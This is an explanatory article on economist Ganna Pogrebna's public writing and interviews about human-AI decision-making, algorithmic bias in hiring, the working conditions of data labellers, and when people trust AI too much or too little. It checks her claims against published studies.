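# Ganna Pogrebna's public writing on human-AI decision-making, bias and trust

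## Who is Ganna Pogrebna, and what has she written about people and AI?

Ganna Pogrebna is an economist and decision theorist who studies how people choose under risk, and how people and algorithms make decisions together. Decision theory studies how people should choose, and how they actually choose, when the outcome is uncertain. She calls herself a behavioural data scientist. Her field combines behavioural science and data science to model what people do and to design systems around it. She holds a chair at Queen's University Belfast and leads the behavioural data science work at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Besides academic papers, she produces articles, podcasts, videos and policy reports for people outside academia.

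Pogrebna studied economics at the University of Missouri–Kansas City and then at Innsbruck, where she took her doctorate. She then held research posts in Austria, Germany, the United States and Britain. Her work turned towards machines in 2013, when an engineering department hired her. In *Ganna Pogrebna on behavioural data science, machine bias* (2025), an interview with Ross Dawson for his podcast Humans + AI, she said the department asked what she wanted to be called, and she combined the two fields she worked on, behaviour and data science. The department was probably Warwick Manufacturing Group, part of the University of Warwick. The World Economic Forum's profile *Ganna Pogrebna* lists a post there as associate professor of decision science and service systems, but gives no year.

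Pogrebna's online profiles date from different years and list different posts. She ran the Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Futures Institute at Charles Sturt University in Australia until August 2025, and her author page at The Conversation still lists that job. She is now the David Trimble Chair in Leadership and Organisational Transformation at Queen's and the Turing Institute's lead for behavioural data science, and Dawson was introducing her with both titles by November 2025. She also keeps a link with the University of Sydney Business School, apparently in an honorary role. Her own biography, *About Ganna*, still gives her older title of research professor, but she spoke to Dawson about her Sydney professorship in the past tense.

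### The public record

Pogrebna writes mostly for other academics. According to the European Leadership Network's page *Ganna Pogrebna*, she has published more than 150 peer-reviewed articles and led research for bodies including the World Bank, the UK Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agency GCHQ. She has written much less for the general public, and only some of that is about decisions that people and algorithms share.

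The articles in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, are easy to find but not much help on that subject. *My Blogs*, the inventory on Pogrebna's website, lists three. The earliest, from June 2024, appeared elsewhere as *A click too far with a banana for comparison* (2024). It is about Banana, a free online game in which players click on a picture of a banana and occasionally receive a decorative "skin". More than 850,000 people were playing it at once. Pogrebna explains the appeal partly through diminishing marginal utility, the economists' term for each additional unit of something adding less satisfaction than the last. *AI is a multi-billion dollar industry* (2024), published in October, concerns AI but focuses on the pay and working conditions of the people who label training data.

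The third, *Range anxiety* (2025), is about why Australians buy hybrid cars instead of fully electric ones. A new electric car goes more than 450 kilometres on a charge, and the average Australian car covers about 33 kilometres a day, so Pogrebna argues that range cannot be the real obstacle. She says drivers doubt that they will find a public charger that works. The article is therefore about trust in a technology, in this case public chargers. It is also a fair example of her writing for the public, in which she checks a familiar explanation for what people do against a few numbers and replaces it with a behavioural one.

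Interviews are the better source for her views on people and AI. They go back at least to AI Time Journal's *Interview with Ganna Pogrebna* (2020), which dealt with diversity in data science and her work as a podcast host. She lists six podcast appearances. One of them, The Curious Advantage Podcast's *Cyber attacks, Psychology and Curiosity with Gana Pogrebna*, covered human and machine bias and "hybrid models" of decision-making. In another, which Metacast's *Ganna Pogrebna* summarises, she talked about people who overrate their own driving and the need for qualitative research when building algorithms. Her conversation with Dawson, which runs forty minutes and has a transcript, is the fullest statement available. It is unscripted, and she gives examples from memory without references, some of which need checking against the original reports before anyone relies on them.

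She publishes a LinkedIn newsletter, Behavioural Data Science Week, and several video series. Pogrebna's video page (2025) includes two half-hour episodes of DeCODE, a show about humans and AI, and longer conversations called Data Driven Chat. In one of those conversations, Merve Hickok discusses AI bias in managing staff; in another, Maria Axente discusses how to balance what AI can do with trusted use. Pogrebna hosts these shows, so much of their content comes from her guests. She also makes a Formula 1 podcast with Patrick Henz for fun. Journalists ask her for comment, and her list includes articles that Marni Rose McFall wrote for Newsweek on a gender divide in AI and Benjamin Plackett wrote for Chemical and Engineering News on cancer diagnosis.

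Her policy writing is more formal. She has written on nuclear decision-making for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, most recently in a report with Rishi Paul dated 27 February 2026. The report presents the findings of a workshop, so its conclusions are not hers alone. Her short statement in the Churchill Fellowship's profile *Ganna Pogrebna* also dates from 2026. The Fellowship, a British charity, pays for people to study practice abroad, and her project is to find out how leaders in Japan, Singapore and the United States run teams in which people work alongside AI systems, robots and other automation. She plans to turn what she learns into practical guidance for UK institutions. The statement sets out the project's questions and does not yet include findings.

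She co-wrote *Navigating New Cyber Risks* (2019), a guide for businesses, and *The Big Bad Bias Book* (2025), a catalogue of human biases. Her books also include *The Smartest Animal of Them All*, for children.

The most substantial is *The Cambridge Handbook of Behavioural Data Science*, which Cambridge University Press published on 18 June 2026. The Portobello Bookshop lists Thomas T. Hills as her co-editor. The German bookseller Osiander lists the hardback at 834 pages and €271.99, so it is a book for libraries more than for the public. Its contributors come from psychology, economics, computer science, engineering and philosophy, and the editors have arranged their chapters in four parts: Human Behaviour, Algorithmic Behaviour, Systems and Culture, and Applications. The topics include cognitive modelling (building formal models of how people think), explainable AI (methods for showing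 why a system produced a given output), social network analysis and the ethics of large language models.

That plan treats algorithms, like people, as things whose behaviour researchers can observe and predict, and not only as tools for studying people. Nick Chater of Warwick Business School takes a narrower view in an endorsement that Cambridge University Press prints with its description. He writes of using the digital traces of real behaviour to understand individuals and societies, so machines supply data about the people being studied. Pogrebna told Dawson that she was trying "to make machines more human", by which she meant building them around human values. The term "behavioural data science" is still loose enough to cover both approaches.

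### Five terms and one loan

Pogrebna's public work relies on a few terms that are easy to confuse, but an invented example can help distinguish them. A baker asks a bank for a £10,000 loan. An algorithm that the bank trained on its own past lending gives a score of 48 out of 100. The bank's guideline is to lend at 60 or above, but the clerk who receives the score makes the final decision and may overrule the score.

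Suppose the clerk saw another bakery fail last month. With that memory still vivid, he puts the chance that this baker will default at one in five, although the bank's records for similar businesses suggest one in twenty-five. His overestimate reflects a *cognitive bias*, a systematic, predictable departure of human judgement from a standard of rational judgement. Here the standard is the bank's records, and the error is predictable because recent and memorable failures push most people towards the same overestimate. If he had misread a figure instead, that would be a mistake but not a cognitive bias.

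The algorithm took 15 points off the baker's score for her postcode, because earlier clerks turned down people from that district whether or not they could repay. Without the deduction she would have scored 63 and passed. This is *algorithmic bias*, an algorithm's systematic tendency to treat some people or cases worse for reasons that should not count. A low score for a low income would not be algorithmic bias, since income affects repayment. Somebody has to decide which reasons should count, because statistics alone cannot settle that.

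Now the clerk sees 48 and refuses the loan without opening the file, where three years of accounts show a steady profit. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is also *overreliance*, which means following an AI system when it is wrong and the person could have known better. The two often occur together, but they differ. If the score had been right, his failure to check would still have been automation bias, but not overreliance. If he had read the file carefully and found no sign of trouble with the score, following it would have been bad luck, and neither term would apply.

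A month later the bank discovers the postcode fault. The clerk, annoyed, stops looking at scores for any applicant. If the algorithm, even with the fault, judges 88 of every 100 loans correctly and the clerk alone gets 80 right, he now makes eight more mistakes per hundred loans than he would by following it. This is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it beats human judgement. It would be sensible to ignore the algorithm if it did worse than the clerk, or to distrust it only for that one postcode.

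Within a few weeks, the same man has trusted the machine both too much and too little. Telling him either to trust AI more or to trust it less would have made one of those errors worse.

### Her central idea

Pogrebna mainly proposes using the strengths of humans and algorithms to offset each other's weaknesses. She told Dawson that in much of her work she looks for human bias in organisations and uses algorithms to counter it. She also does the reverse, trying to "understand machine bias and offset it with human decision making." At the bank, the score could correct the clerk's exaggerated fear of bakeries, because it is based on thousands of loans and one recent failure barely changes it. The clerk could notice that the score shouldn't depend on a postcode.

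This only works if people and machines make different mistakes, which Pogrebna believes they do. She told Dawson that a child who has seen one toy duck can recognise the next, while a machine needs to see ducks millions of times. The contrast is a bit too stark, because a model that has already learned from millions of other pictures can pick up a new category from a few examples, but few people in the field would dispute the general point. Some years earlier, *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling and colleagues, 2021) had argued that AI systems would for the time being have fundamentally different cognitive qualities from living ones. It also asks whether developers should pursue AI "partners" with human-level intelligence or concentrate on making up for human limits, and concludes that people who work with these systems need a sound mental model of how they operate. Pogrebna's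 position is close to this. When Dawson suggested that designers should keep AI recognisably unlike people, she replied that it was already unlike them, and that the harder job was teaching people to remember it.

So others share this idea, and she does not present it as a guarantee. In the same conversation she said that an organisation should find out where a problem comes from before asking whether it needs an algorithm at all, and that sometimes the algorithm makes matters worse. Her report with Paul examines that possibility in the nuclear setting, where human judgement and AI can reinforce each other's risks.

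She gives no figures, but the loan example allows a rough calculation. The algorithm is wrong on 12 loans in 100 and the clerk on 20. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 2.4 loans in 100 (12 per cent of 20), but they will disagree on about 27. The algorithm is right in 17.6 of those disagreements and the clerk in 9.6. To offset the algorithm's errors with the clerk's judgement, the bank therefore needs a way to pick the right side in more than about 65 per cent of the disagreements. Otherwise, it would do at least as well to follow the algorithm's score every time.

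The clerk's and the algorithm's errors may also be related. If the clerk would have misjudged all 12 loans that the algorithm gets wrong too, the clerk can't catch those mistakes, and the pair can never do better than the algorithm alone. This is a concern for Pogrebna's proposal, because the algorithm in the example learned its prejudice about the postcode from clerks. Pogrebna herself told Dawson that behind practically every algorithm there is human data, with human biases in it.

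## Where does she say algorithmic bias comes from, and what would she do about it?

Pogrebna traces algorithmic bias to the human data behind the algorithm. In her interview with Dawson, *Ganna Pogrebna on behavioural data science, machine bias*, she said that people have usually labelled those data, and that their biases end up in the algorithm unless somebody deals with them "at the right time". She said that most of us overlook this and assume that algorithms work on their own.

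A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "duck" for a photograph or "invite" or "reject" for a CV. Training adjusts a program's internal settings until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. If the recruiters who supplied the labels rejected capable women, the program is trained to reject them too. Testing it on more CVs labelled by the same recruiters would count those rejections as correct. Deleting the applicant's gender helps less than one might expect, because a college or sports club can reveal it.

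The program can also make the bias worse. Suppose recruiters invited 55 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women whose CVs were otherwise alike. A program that gives each CV the more likely decision would invite all of the men and none of the women, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to 100. It would still match the recruiters' decisions 55 per cent of the time, the highest rate any program could achieve with those CVs.

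Pogrebna gave a wider account in an interview that GRC World Forums, a conference organiser, published in March 2024. She again traced bias to the data, distinguishing historical bias, biased sampling and biased labelling, but also to the design of the algorithm and to feedback loops, in which a system reinforces its own decisions over time. For example, if the program above picked this year's staff, next year's records would contain no successful women.

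The wider account is better because some algorithmic bias arises without anyone being prejudiced. If a hospital trains a program on its own patients, and most of them are old, the program may give poor results for the young. Other bias comes from deciding what the program is for. In Kellogg Insight's *Beware AI's Very Human Biases*, the researcher Charlesworth points out that the people who choose what a system should optimise, on social media for example, may have different incentives from the people who use it. The Conversation's *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm*, from August 2026, adds choices about which data matter and how much risk is acceptable. All of these are human decisions, so they fit Pogrebna's general claim, but correcting the labels would not fix them.

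### Two examples from hiring

Pogrebna's first example for Dawson was Amazon. She said the company trained a hiring algorithm for its software engineering department, where "every single person" was male, and that the algorithm marked down CVs that mentioned a women's award or a women's college.

The story goes back to Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report that drew on five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models looked for patterns in CVs that the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The report does not support "every single person", because the CVs came from applicants rather than the staff of one department, and Amazon did not disclose how many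 of its technical staff were women.

Her account of the discrimination itself is about right. According to Dastin, Amazon's models penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common skills such as programming languages, and favoured verbs that appear more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways when sorting candidates.

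The correction matters for her argument because a shortage of women among the applicants is a sampling problem, while a habit of rejecting the women who did apply would be a problem with human judgement. The Reuters report does not make clear how the models learned which past applicants were good, so the case cannot show how much of the bias came from recruiters.

It is also unclear how much harm the tool did. The people who spoke to Dastin said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

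The second example comes from Pogrebna's own work. She told Dawson that her team took one recording of a person answering interview questions in front of a green screen and made two versions, one with a plain background and one with books. The algorithm rated the version with books higher. The design is good because only the background changed, so nothing else about the video can explain the difference. But there seems to be no published study of it, and she did not name the software or say how many recordings the team used or how large the difference was.

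A very similar result did appear in the press. In 2021, journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, tested video software from Retorio, a Munich start-up, that scores job applicants on five personality traits. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, one applicant scored much higher on conscientiousness and much lower on neuroticism with art or a bookshelf behind him than with a plain background. Changes to the sound made little difference. This makes Pogrebna's result believable, although the broadcaster measured personality scores and she described ratings of answers. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes AI assessment of recorded interview answers as widely used.

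### The people who label the data

Pogrebna's remark that "some humans labeled a dataset" refers only briefly to a very large workforce, which she had written about for The Conversation in October 2024. Labellers annotate images, video and text so that a system can find patterns in them. A self-driving car, for instance, needs footage in which someone has labelled the pedestrians and road signs. The large technology firms outsource much of this work to companies such as Scale AI, iMerit and Samasource, and to countries including the Philippines, Kenya, India, Venezuela and Colombia.

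Pogrebna puts the hourly rate for data labelling in Venezuela at between 90 US cents and $2, against $10 to $25 in the United States. Labellers in the Philippines often earn far below the minimum wage, and some suppliers use child labour. Many labellers work in crowded, dusty rooms, often as independent contractors without health care or compensation. Some have to read and label hate speech. Workers can lose pay or their jobs over a mistake, yet they often cannot see the data their employers use to judge them. In 2024, nearly 100 Kenyan workers who did work for companies like Facebook, Scale AI and OpenAI wrote an open letter to President Joe Biden, saying their conditions "amount to modern day slavery".

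Other reporting supports the general picture. Brighter World's *Long hours and low wages* collects press investigations that found staff at a Kenyan office reading disturbing text for as little as $1.32 an hour. The investigations also found labellers elsewhere working more than 18 hours a day for less than their country's minimum wage. The Washington Post found that Scale AI routinely delayed or withheld payments in the Philippines.

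Most of her remedies are labour policies. Pogrebna wants companies to pay a living wage and support unions or cooperatives. She wants governments to require fair practices by law, including a right for workers to know how employers assess them and to contest mistakes. She also asks consumers to favour companies that are open about their suppliers. That last remedy looks weak because she describes the workforce as largely invisible, so consumers can hardly tell which companies treat it well.

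The article is about exploitation, and she does not claim in it that bad conditions produce biased labels. She does point out that a worker who never learns which answers were wrong cannot improve. A worker who fears losing pay also has good reason to give the answer that the client's instructions favour. In that case, the bias in the label may come from whoever wrote the instructions, probably in an office far from Nairobi.

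The industry has grown since. Asplund, in *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, reports that the labelling company Mercor reached $100 million in annualised revenue in February 2025, and that Handshake's AI business reached $50 million in May. He links the growth to the leading laboratories' move to reasoning models. In August 2026, however, The Conversation's *An AI job boom?* described the work as often low-paid, repetitive and precarious, and listed banks, insurers, health care and defence among the industries that depend on it. Pogrebna had complained that workers could not see how employers judged them. Yang, a research fellow in Melbourne, wrote that data workers may not even know whether they answer to a human manager or an AI agent, which weakens their ability to bargain.

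### Finding the source

Pogrebna's first advice is to trace a problem to its source and then ask whether a simple process could replace the algorithm. For example, if a bookshelf in the background changes the score, the employer can tell everybody to record in front of a plain wall. This costs nothing and needs no new software, but it only works for things that applicants can reasonably change. In the Bavarian test, according to Inverse, glasses made an actress seem less conscientious and a headscarf made her seem much less neurotic, while darkening the video of a Black woman made her seem less agreeable and more neurotic. No employer could fairly tell candidates whether to wear a headscarf for the sake of a personality score. It would be more sensible to fix the software or stop using it, and Pogrebna's question about whether an algorithm is needed at all is most useful in such cases.

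She gave more conventional advice in the GRC World Forums interview, where she recommended representative training data, regular audits, systems that can explain their decisions, ethical guidelines, and a varied group of people involved in development. Of these, audits fit best with her own examples. The green-screen experiment was in effect a small audit that changed one feature and kept everything else the same.

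Finding the human source of a bias also requires knowing what to look for. Pogrebna's *Big Bad Bias Book* (2025), which she lists in *My Books* as joint work with Karen Renaud, catalogues 202 human biases in 458 pages. It was published by Behavioural Data Science Press in Sydney and, according to its abstract, gives definitions, origins, recent research and illustrative stories for readers of all ages. The project began some years earlier, since a table by Pogrebna and Renaud (2021) carries the book's web address. That table already sorted biases into individual and social ones, with groupthink, herding and stereotyping among the social.

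Such a list could help a hiring panel think of errors it had overlooked, but it cannot show which of the 202 biases produced a particular set of labels. Several of the biases also overlap. Herding and the bandwagon effect, for example, would look much the same in a panel's votes. Her "bias guardrails", warnings at the points where bias could enter a decision, are a more practical use of the same knowledge.

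### When both make the same mistake

A clerk who shares an algorithm's errors can't catch them. Recruiters may likewise miss an algorithm's preference for candidates in front of bookshelves because they share it. In *Virtual first impressions*, Cook, Thompson and Ross (2023) asked 167 people to rate the trustworthiness of faces in still images of video calls on a seven-point scale. Faces in front of a bookcase averaged 4.63, compared with 4.49 for a blank wall and 4.38 for a living room.

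This is modest evidence. The difference in trust between the bookcase and the blank wall is small, and Cook and colleagues do not report it as significant. They also cite earlier studies of video interviews in which the background made no difference to hiring recommendations. Still, people's preference was in the same direction as the software's. Inverse reports that Retorio defended its scores by saying that such factors count in a normal job interview too. If that is true, a human interviewer is poorly placed to correct the software's bias.

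Suppose the algorithm adds ten points for a bookshelf and the recruiter, without noticing, adds six. Averaging their scores leaves a bonus of eight. A recruiter who doesn't care about bookshelves would bring it down to five. Only a recruiter who deducted ten points for a bookshelf would cancel it out, and a company can't really go looking for such people.

A person may also fail to correct a bias that they do not share. The European Union's Joint Research Centre tested this in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). According to the European Commission, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received advice from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow each system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality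 bias. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI.

That is a serious problem for offsetting as a general method, but it doesn't rule it out. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers mention British child welfare experts who did correct bad algorithmic advice. In their own experiment, however, people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Perhaps the child welfare experts knew things about the families that were not in the data. For hiring, where Pogrebna finds her examples, Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions are still scarce.

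### Fair by which measure?

Even a person with perfect judgement would need to know which kind of unfairness to remove. For example, a screening program might assess two groups of 100 job applicants, where 60 people in group A and 30 in group B could do the job. In both groups, it invites 80 per cent of the suitable people and 20 per cent of the unsuitable ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
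| Suitable applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Suitable applicants invited | 48 | 24 |
| Unsuitable applicants invited | 8 | 14 |
| Total invited | 56 | 38 |
| Suitable share of those invited | 86% | 63% |

The program has identical error rates for both groups, but it gives group A more invitations. An invitation is also a better sign of ability in group A than in group B, so an employer might start to discount group B's invitations.

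If a recruiter corrects every one of the program's mistakes, she invites 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. The gap in invitations then grows from 18 to 30. Whether she has removed bias or added to it depends on whether we measure bias by errors or by that gap.

The measures conflict because the groups contain different numbers of suitable people. Those numbers usually come from human judgements too, so they have the same problem as the labels. Pogrebna did not discuss competing measures with Dawson, though she agreed with him that nobody has a completely objective view. Somebody therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice.

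### Making the checks compulsory

Pogrebna's most developed answer to who should decide is in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna, 2019), a chapter she wrote with the legal scholar Karen Yeung and the computer scientist Andrew Howes. It was published in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* in July 2020. The three want the law to hold AI systems to human rights standards. They object to "ethics washing", by which they mean voluntary codes that let technology companies choose their own principles and ignore them without penalty.

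Yeung and colleagues name four places where bias can enter: the developers, the model, the training data, and the setting in which people use the system. Checking only the data would therefore miss bias that enters elsewhere. They want checks from the first proposal onwards, and group these checks under four principles.

The first principle is design and deliberation. If a system poses a high risk to people's rights, its designers must consult those it would affect and redesign it if necessary. The second is assessment and testing, which covers the training data and continues after launch, with a public record of changes that follow from adverse incidents. If the threat to rights is disproportionate, the developer must not proceed with the system in that form. The third is oversight by an independent regulator with powers to investigate and punish. The fourth is traceability, which requires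 developers to document their main decisions and build systems that keep logs.

Yeung and colleagues borrow the regulator's method from the "safety case" that operators of offshore oil rigs must prepare. The operator identifies the major hazards, explains how it will control them, and must persuade the regulator that its reasoning is sound. The regulator can reject the case, and later checks whether the controls work. For a hiring tool, the employer or its supplier would have to show that the tool did not discriminate unlawfully, instead of leaving rejected applicants to prove that it did. Compulsory logs would also have helped establish what Amazon's recruiters did with the rankings, about which outsiders still have only conflicting statements.

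Human rights law also has a method for handling conflicts between principles. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict many rights only if the law provides for the restriction, it serves one of a few listed purposes, and it goes no further than necessary. Courts have applied this test for decades, so developers have rulings to consult, whereas most ethics codes don't mention that their principles can conflict. An employer choosing between equal error rates and equal invitations would have to justify the choice to a body that could reject its reasons, although the test alone would not determine which to choose.

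Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that engineers could not formally verify machine-learning systems with the methods of the time, that is, prove that a program does what its specification requires and nothing else, and that few people had training in both software and human rights law. They also acknowledge criticism of safety cases, including the danger that a company trying to show that its system is safe will look mainly for evidence that it is. They expect freedom of expression to be "fiendishly difficult" to build into software, and freedom from unlawful discrimination to be easier. Judging by the example of the two groups of applicants, it may not be much easier, since an engineer cannot write the requirement until someone has settled what equal treatment means.

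## When does she think people trust AI too much or too little?

Pogrebna thinks that most people trust chatbots too much, because they expect a precision that chatbots do not have. In her interview with Dawson, *Ganna Pogrebna on behavioural data science, machine bias*, she said that most of the many executive teams she works with want exact statistics and impeccable research from ChatGPT or Claude. She called the tools "completely inappropriate for that". People also tend to use chatbots the way they use Google. They type in a question without saying who they are or what the answer is for, and then complain that the reply was useless or full of false information.

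Her best example is an exercise for her executive students. Before the next lecture, half the class must summarise a real article and the other half an article that does not exist. Most people, she said, put the title into ChatGPT and "happily submit that summary". This is overreliance in the strict sense, since the summary is wrong and a library search would have shown that the article doesn't exist. But the example is an anecdote, without class sizes or percentages. It also doesn't test trust in AI alone, because the students got the title from their professor, and few people expect a professor to set reading that does not exist.

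The other anecdote is about four candidates her team interviewed for engineering jobs. When invited to ask questions, three asked exactly the same ones. Pogrebna concluded that they had memorised suggestions from ChatGPT. The team hired the fourth, whose questions were more creative, though she admitted that this candidate might have used AI too. Her explanation for the other three is reasonable but still a guess, because candidates asked stock questions long before chatbots existed. If she is right, their mistake was different from the students'. The questions themselves were fine, but they didn't impress the interviewers once another candidate had asked them.

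Surveys can't confirm the stories, but they suggest that people take factual questions to chatbots. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults, found that searching for information was the most common use, reported by 45 per cent of men and 39 per cent of women. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations and asked whom they would turn to: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The students mostly preferred people for social and moral questions and AI for factual ones, such as the exact year of an invention. Pogrebna, however, says chatbots are bad at exact facts. Students who trusted other people less were more likely to choose AI. The sample was small, and nearly all of it came from one age group.

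She advises users to give the chatbot plenty of context before asking anything, including who they are, what the task is, what role the chatbot should play and what kind of output they want. They should then treat the reply as brainstorming and check that any source in it exists, because she considers invented references the biggest problem. She dislikes the word "hallucinations" for these and prefers to call them mistakes. Telling a chatbot that it is advising a chief executive may produce a more useful answer, but the user still has to check its sources.

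All this leaves users to check AI's answers for themselves. A German court was less willing to leave that to them in a 2026 case about false answers in Google's AI overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. According to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), Google argued that users knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court rejected this defence because nothing had warned readers that the content was unreliable. Pogrebna's students had chosen to open ChatGPT, but people who read a search summary may not think of it as asking an AI. Pew found that about six in ten American adults read these summaries.

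### Who gets a second chance?

Pogrebna also told Dawson that "we normally judge an algorithm on intent, and we judge people on output." If she had promised to record the podcast and not shown up, she said, he would immediately have thought her unreliable. But she said people who get wrong information from an algorithm will trust it again when its developer announces an improved version.

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021), the largest study of the question, found nearly the reverse. Its 5,904 American participants read short scenarios in which the actor was randomly described as a human or a machine. When a car hit someone after a tree fell or a person jumped into the road, participants forgave a human driver more readily than a self-driving car. When the scenario was about unfair hiring or admissions, they were harder on the human than on the machine.

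Hidalgo and colleagues then used more than 27,000 responses to model how wrong an action seemed, based on how harmful and how intentional it seemed. Harm alone explained over 40 per cent of the variation, and intention alone no more than 2 per cent. Intention mattered in combination with harm, and mostly for humans. Respondents condemned a harmful act much more if a human seemed to have meant it, but judged machines almost entirely on the harm. Hidalgo sums this up as judging humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. He admits that the model is rough, because calling the actor a machine also changed how harmful and intentional the act seemed. The respondents were also reading stories and had not been let down themselves.

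Pogrebna's example fits Hidalgo's rule better than her own rule. She introduced it with "if I lied to you", and lying requires intent. If her train had broken down, she would still have been absent, but Dawson would probably not have held it against her. Hidalgo's rule also explains why people judge a colleague who cites a non-existent article more harshly than the chatbot that invented it. The colleague may look dishonest, but few people think a chatbot meant to deceive them.

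This could change as machines become more capable. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines?*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo varied how human-like a machine appeared in a randomised experiment. People judged it more as they would a human when it seemed better able to plan and act, but not when it seemed better able to feel. People may therefore give less benefit of the doubt to chatbots that carry out tasks on their own.

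Her claim is also about use, and a person can stop using a satnav without blaming it. The classic finding on use is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues demonstrated in 2015. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) draws one explanation from earlier research, that people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms and lose trust quickly when they don't get it. If so, Pogrebna's executives risk erring in both directions, because someone who expects perfect statistics trusts the tool too much until the first mistake and perhaps too little afterwards.

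Most of that research used simple forecasting tools. A more recent experiment used generative AI and found a milder reaction. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the ten were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

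A 90 per cent chance of 50 cents is worth 45 cents, and a 50 per cent chance is worth 25. So a participant who expected the tool to keep making errors at the same rate, and did not mind the gamble, should have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. People who had seen a good tool bid less than this, perhaps because they had to write the request themselves and doubted that they could. Participants certainly noticed errors but did not abandon the tool, as bids were only 6 cents lower after five errors than after one, when the calculation would have justified a drop of 20.

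Algorithm aversion also persists. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and defined algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice from an AI. The rate was about 45 per cent in both samples.

These results could all be compatible with Pogrebna's observation about new versions, because in every experiment the participants who saw errors went on to judge the same tool. Trying a new version is sensible because it is to some extent a different product, whereas a colleague who let you down last week is still the same person. Chatbots also let people rephrase a request or edit the reply. In later work, which *Healthy skepticism in AI* recommends, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) links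 this to a sense of control.

Pogrebna's claim about second chances is plausible but untested, and her explanation of it in terms of intent is probably wrong. The claim would be easy to test directly. Participants would see a human or software adviser make mistakes, and half would then hear that the adviser had improved, through training for the human or an update for the software. If Pogrebna is right, the news should restore more trust in the software than in the human.

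### Women and bad first experiences

Pogrebna has also discussed people who trust AI too little. In July 2025, she said in Marni Rose McFall's Newsweek article *AI is Creating a New Gender Divide* that bad early experiences with AI lead women to distrust and avoid it. This resembles algorithm aversion, but it affects women more than men. It is also in some tension with what she told Dawson four months later, since women who avoid AI after a bad experience are not giving the next version another chance.

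The size of the gap depends on what one counts. Ethier (2026), in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging*, reports on a Harvard Business School synthesis of 76 sources from more than 100 countries.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Had used a chatbot, US, 2024 (Pew Research Center) | 39% | 28% |
| Use chatbots, US, 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 50% | 47% |
| Use them daily, US, 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 27% | 20% |
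| Very or extremely confident in using them, US, 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 22% | 15% |
| Use generative AI, all studies and years pooled (Ethier) | 47.8% | 39.3% |

The pooled figures combine old and new studies. Ethier says the gap narrowed over time but has stayed at about 16 per cent since early 2025.

OpenAI's own figures show no gender gap in ChatGPT use. Its *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji and colleagues, reports that typically feminine names rose from 37 per cent of classifiable users in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) warns that names can indicate broad trends but are not an accurate measure of use by gender. Still, Pew asked people directly and found ChatGPT use level at 44 per cent for both men and women. Men and women also seem to use it for much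 the same things. In a separate paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, no gender difference in topics remained significant after statistical correction.

So by the time Newsweek published her comments, women were no longer avoiding the most popular chatbot. At least in the United States, women and men still differ in how often they use these tools and how confident they feel. Repeated bad experiences could produce this difference, because they would affect whether people come back more than whether they ever try. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a similar effect, in which invented information unsettles newcomers and makes them doubt the skill they thought they were gaining.

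Usage figures alone don't show whether women use AI less because they trust it less or for other reasons. Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) found in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* that a gap remained even when men and women had equal access, so access can't fully explain it. The research reported in Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* points to women's attitude to risk and their greater exposure to it. Some women may also avoid AI because their employer forbids it, which wouldn't necessarily mean they distrust it. The Washington Times (2025) reports a study in which women were more likely than men to obey a ban on AI tools, while use by both rose sharply once the tools were allowed.

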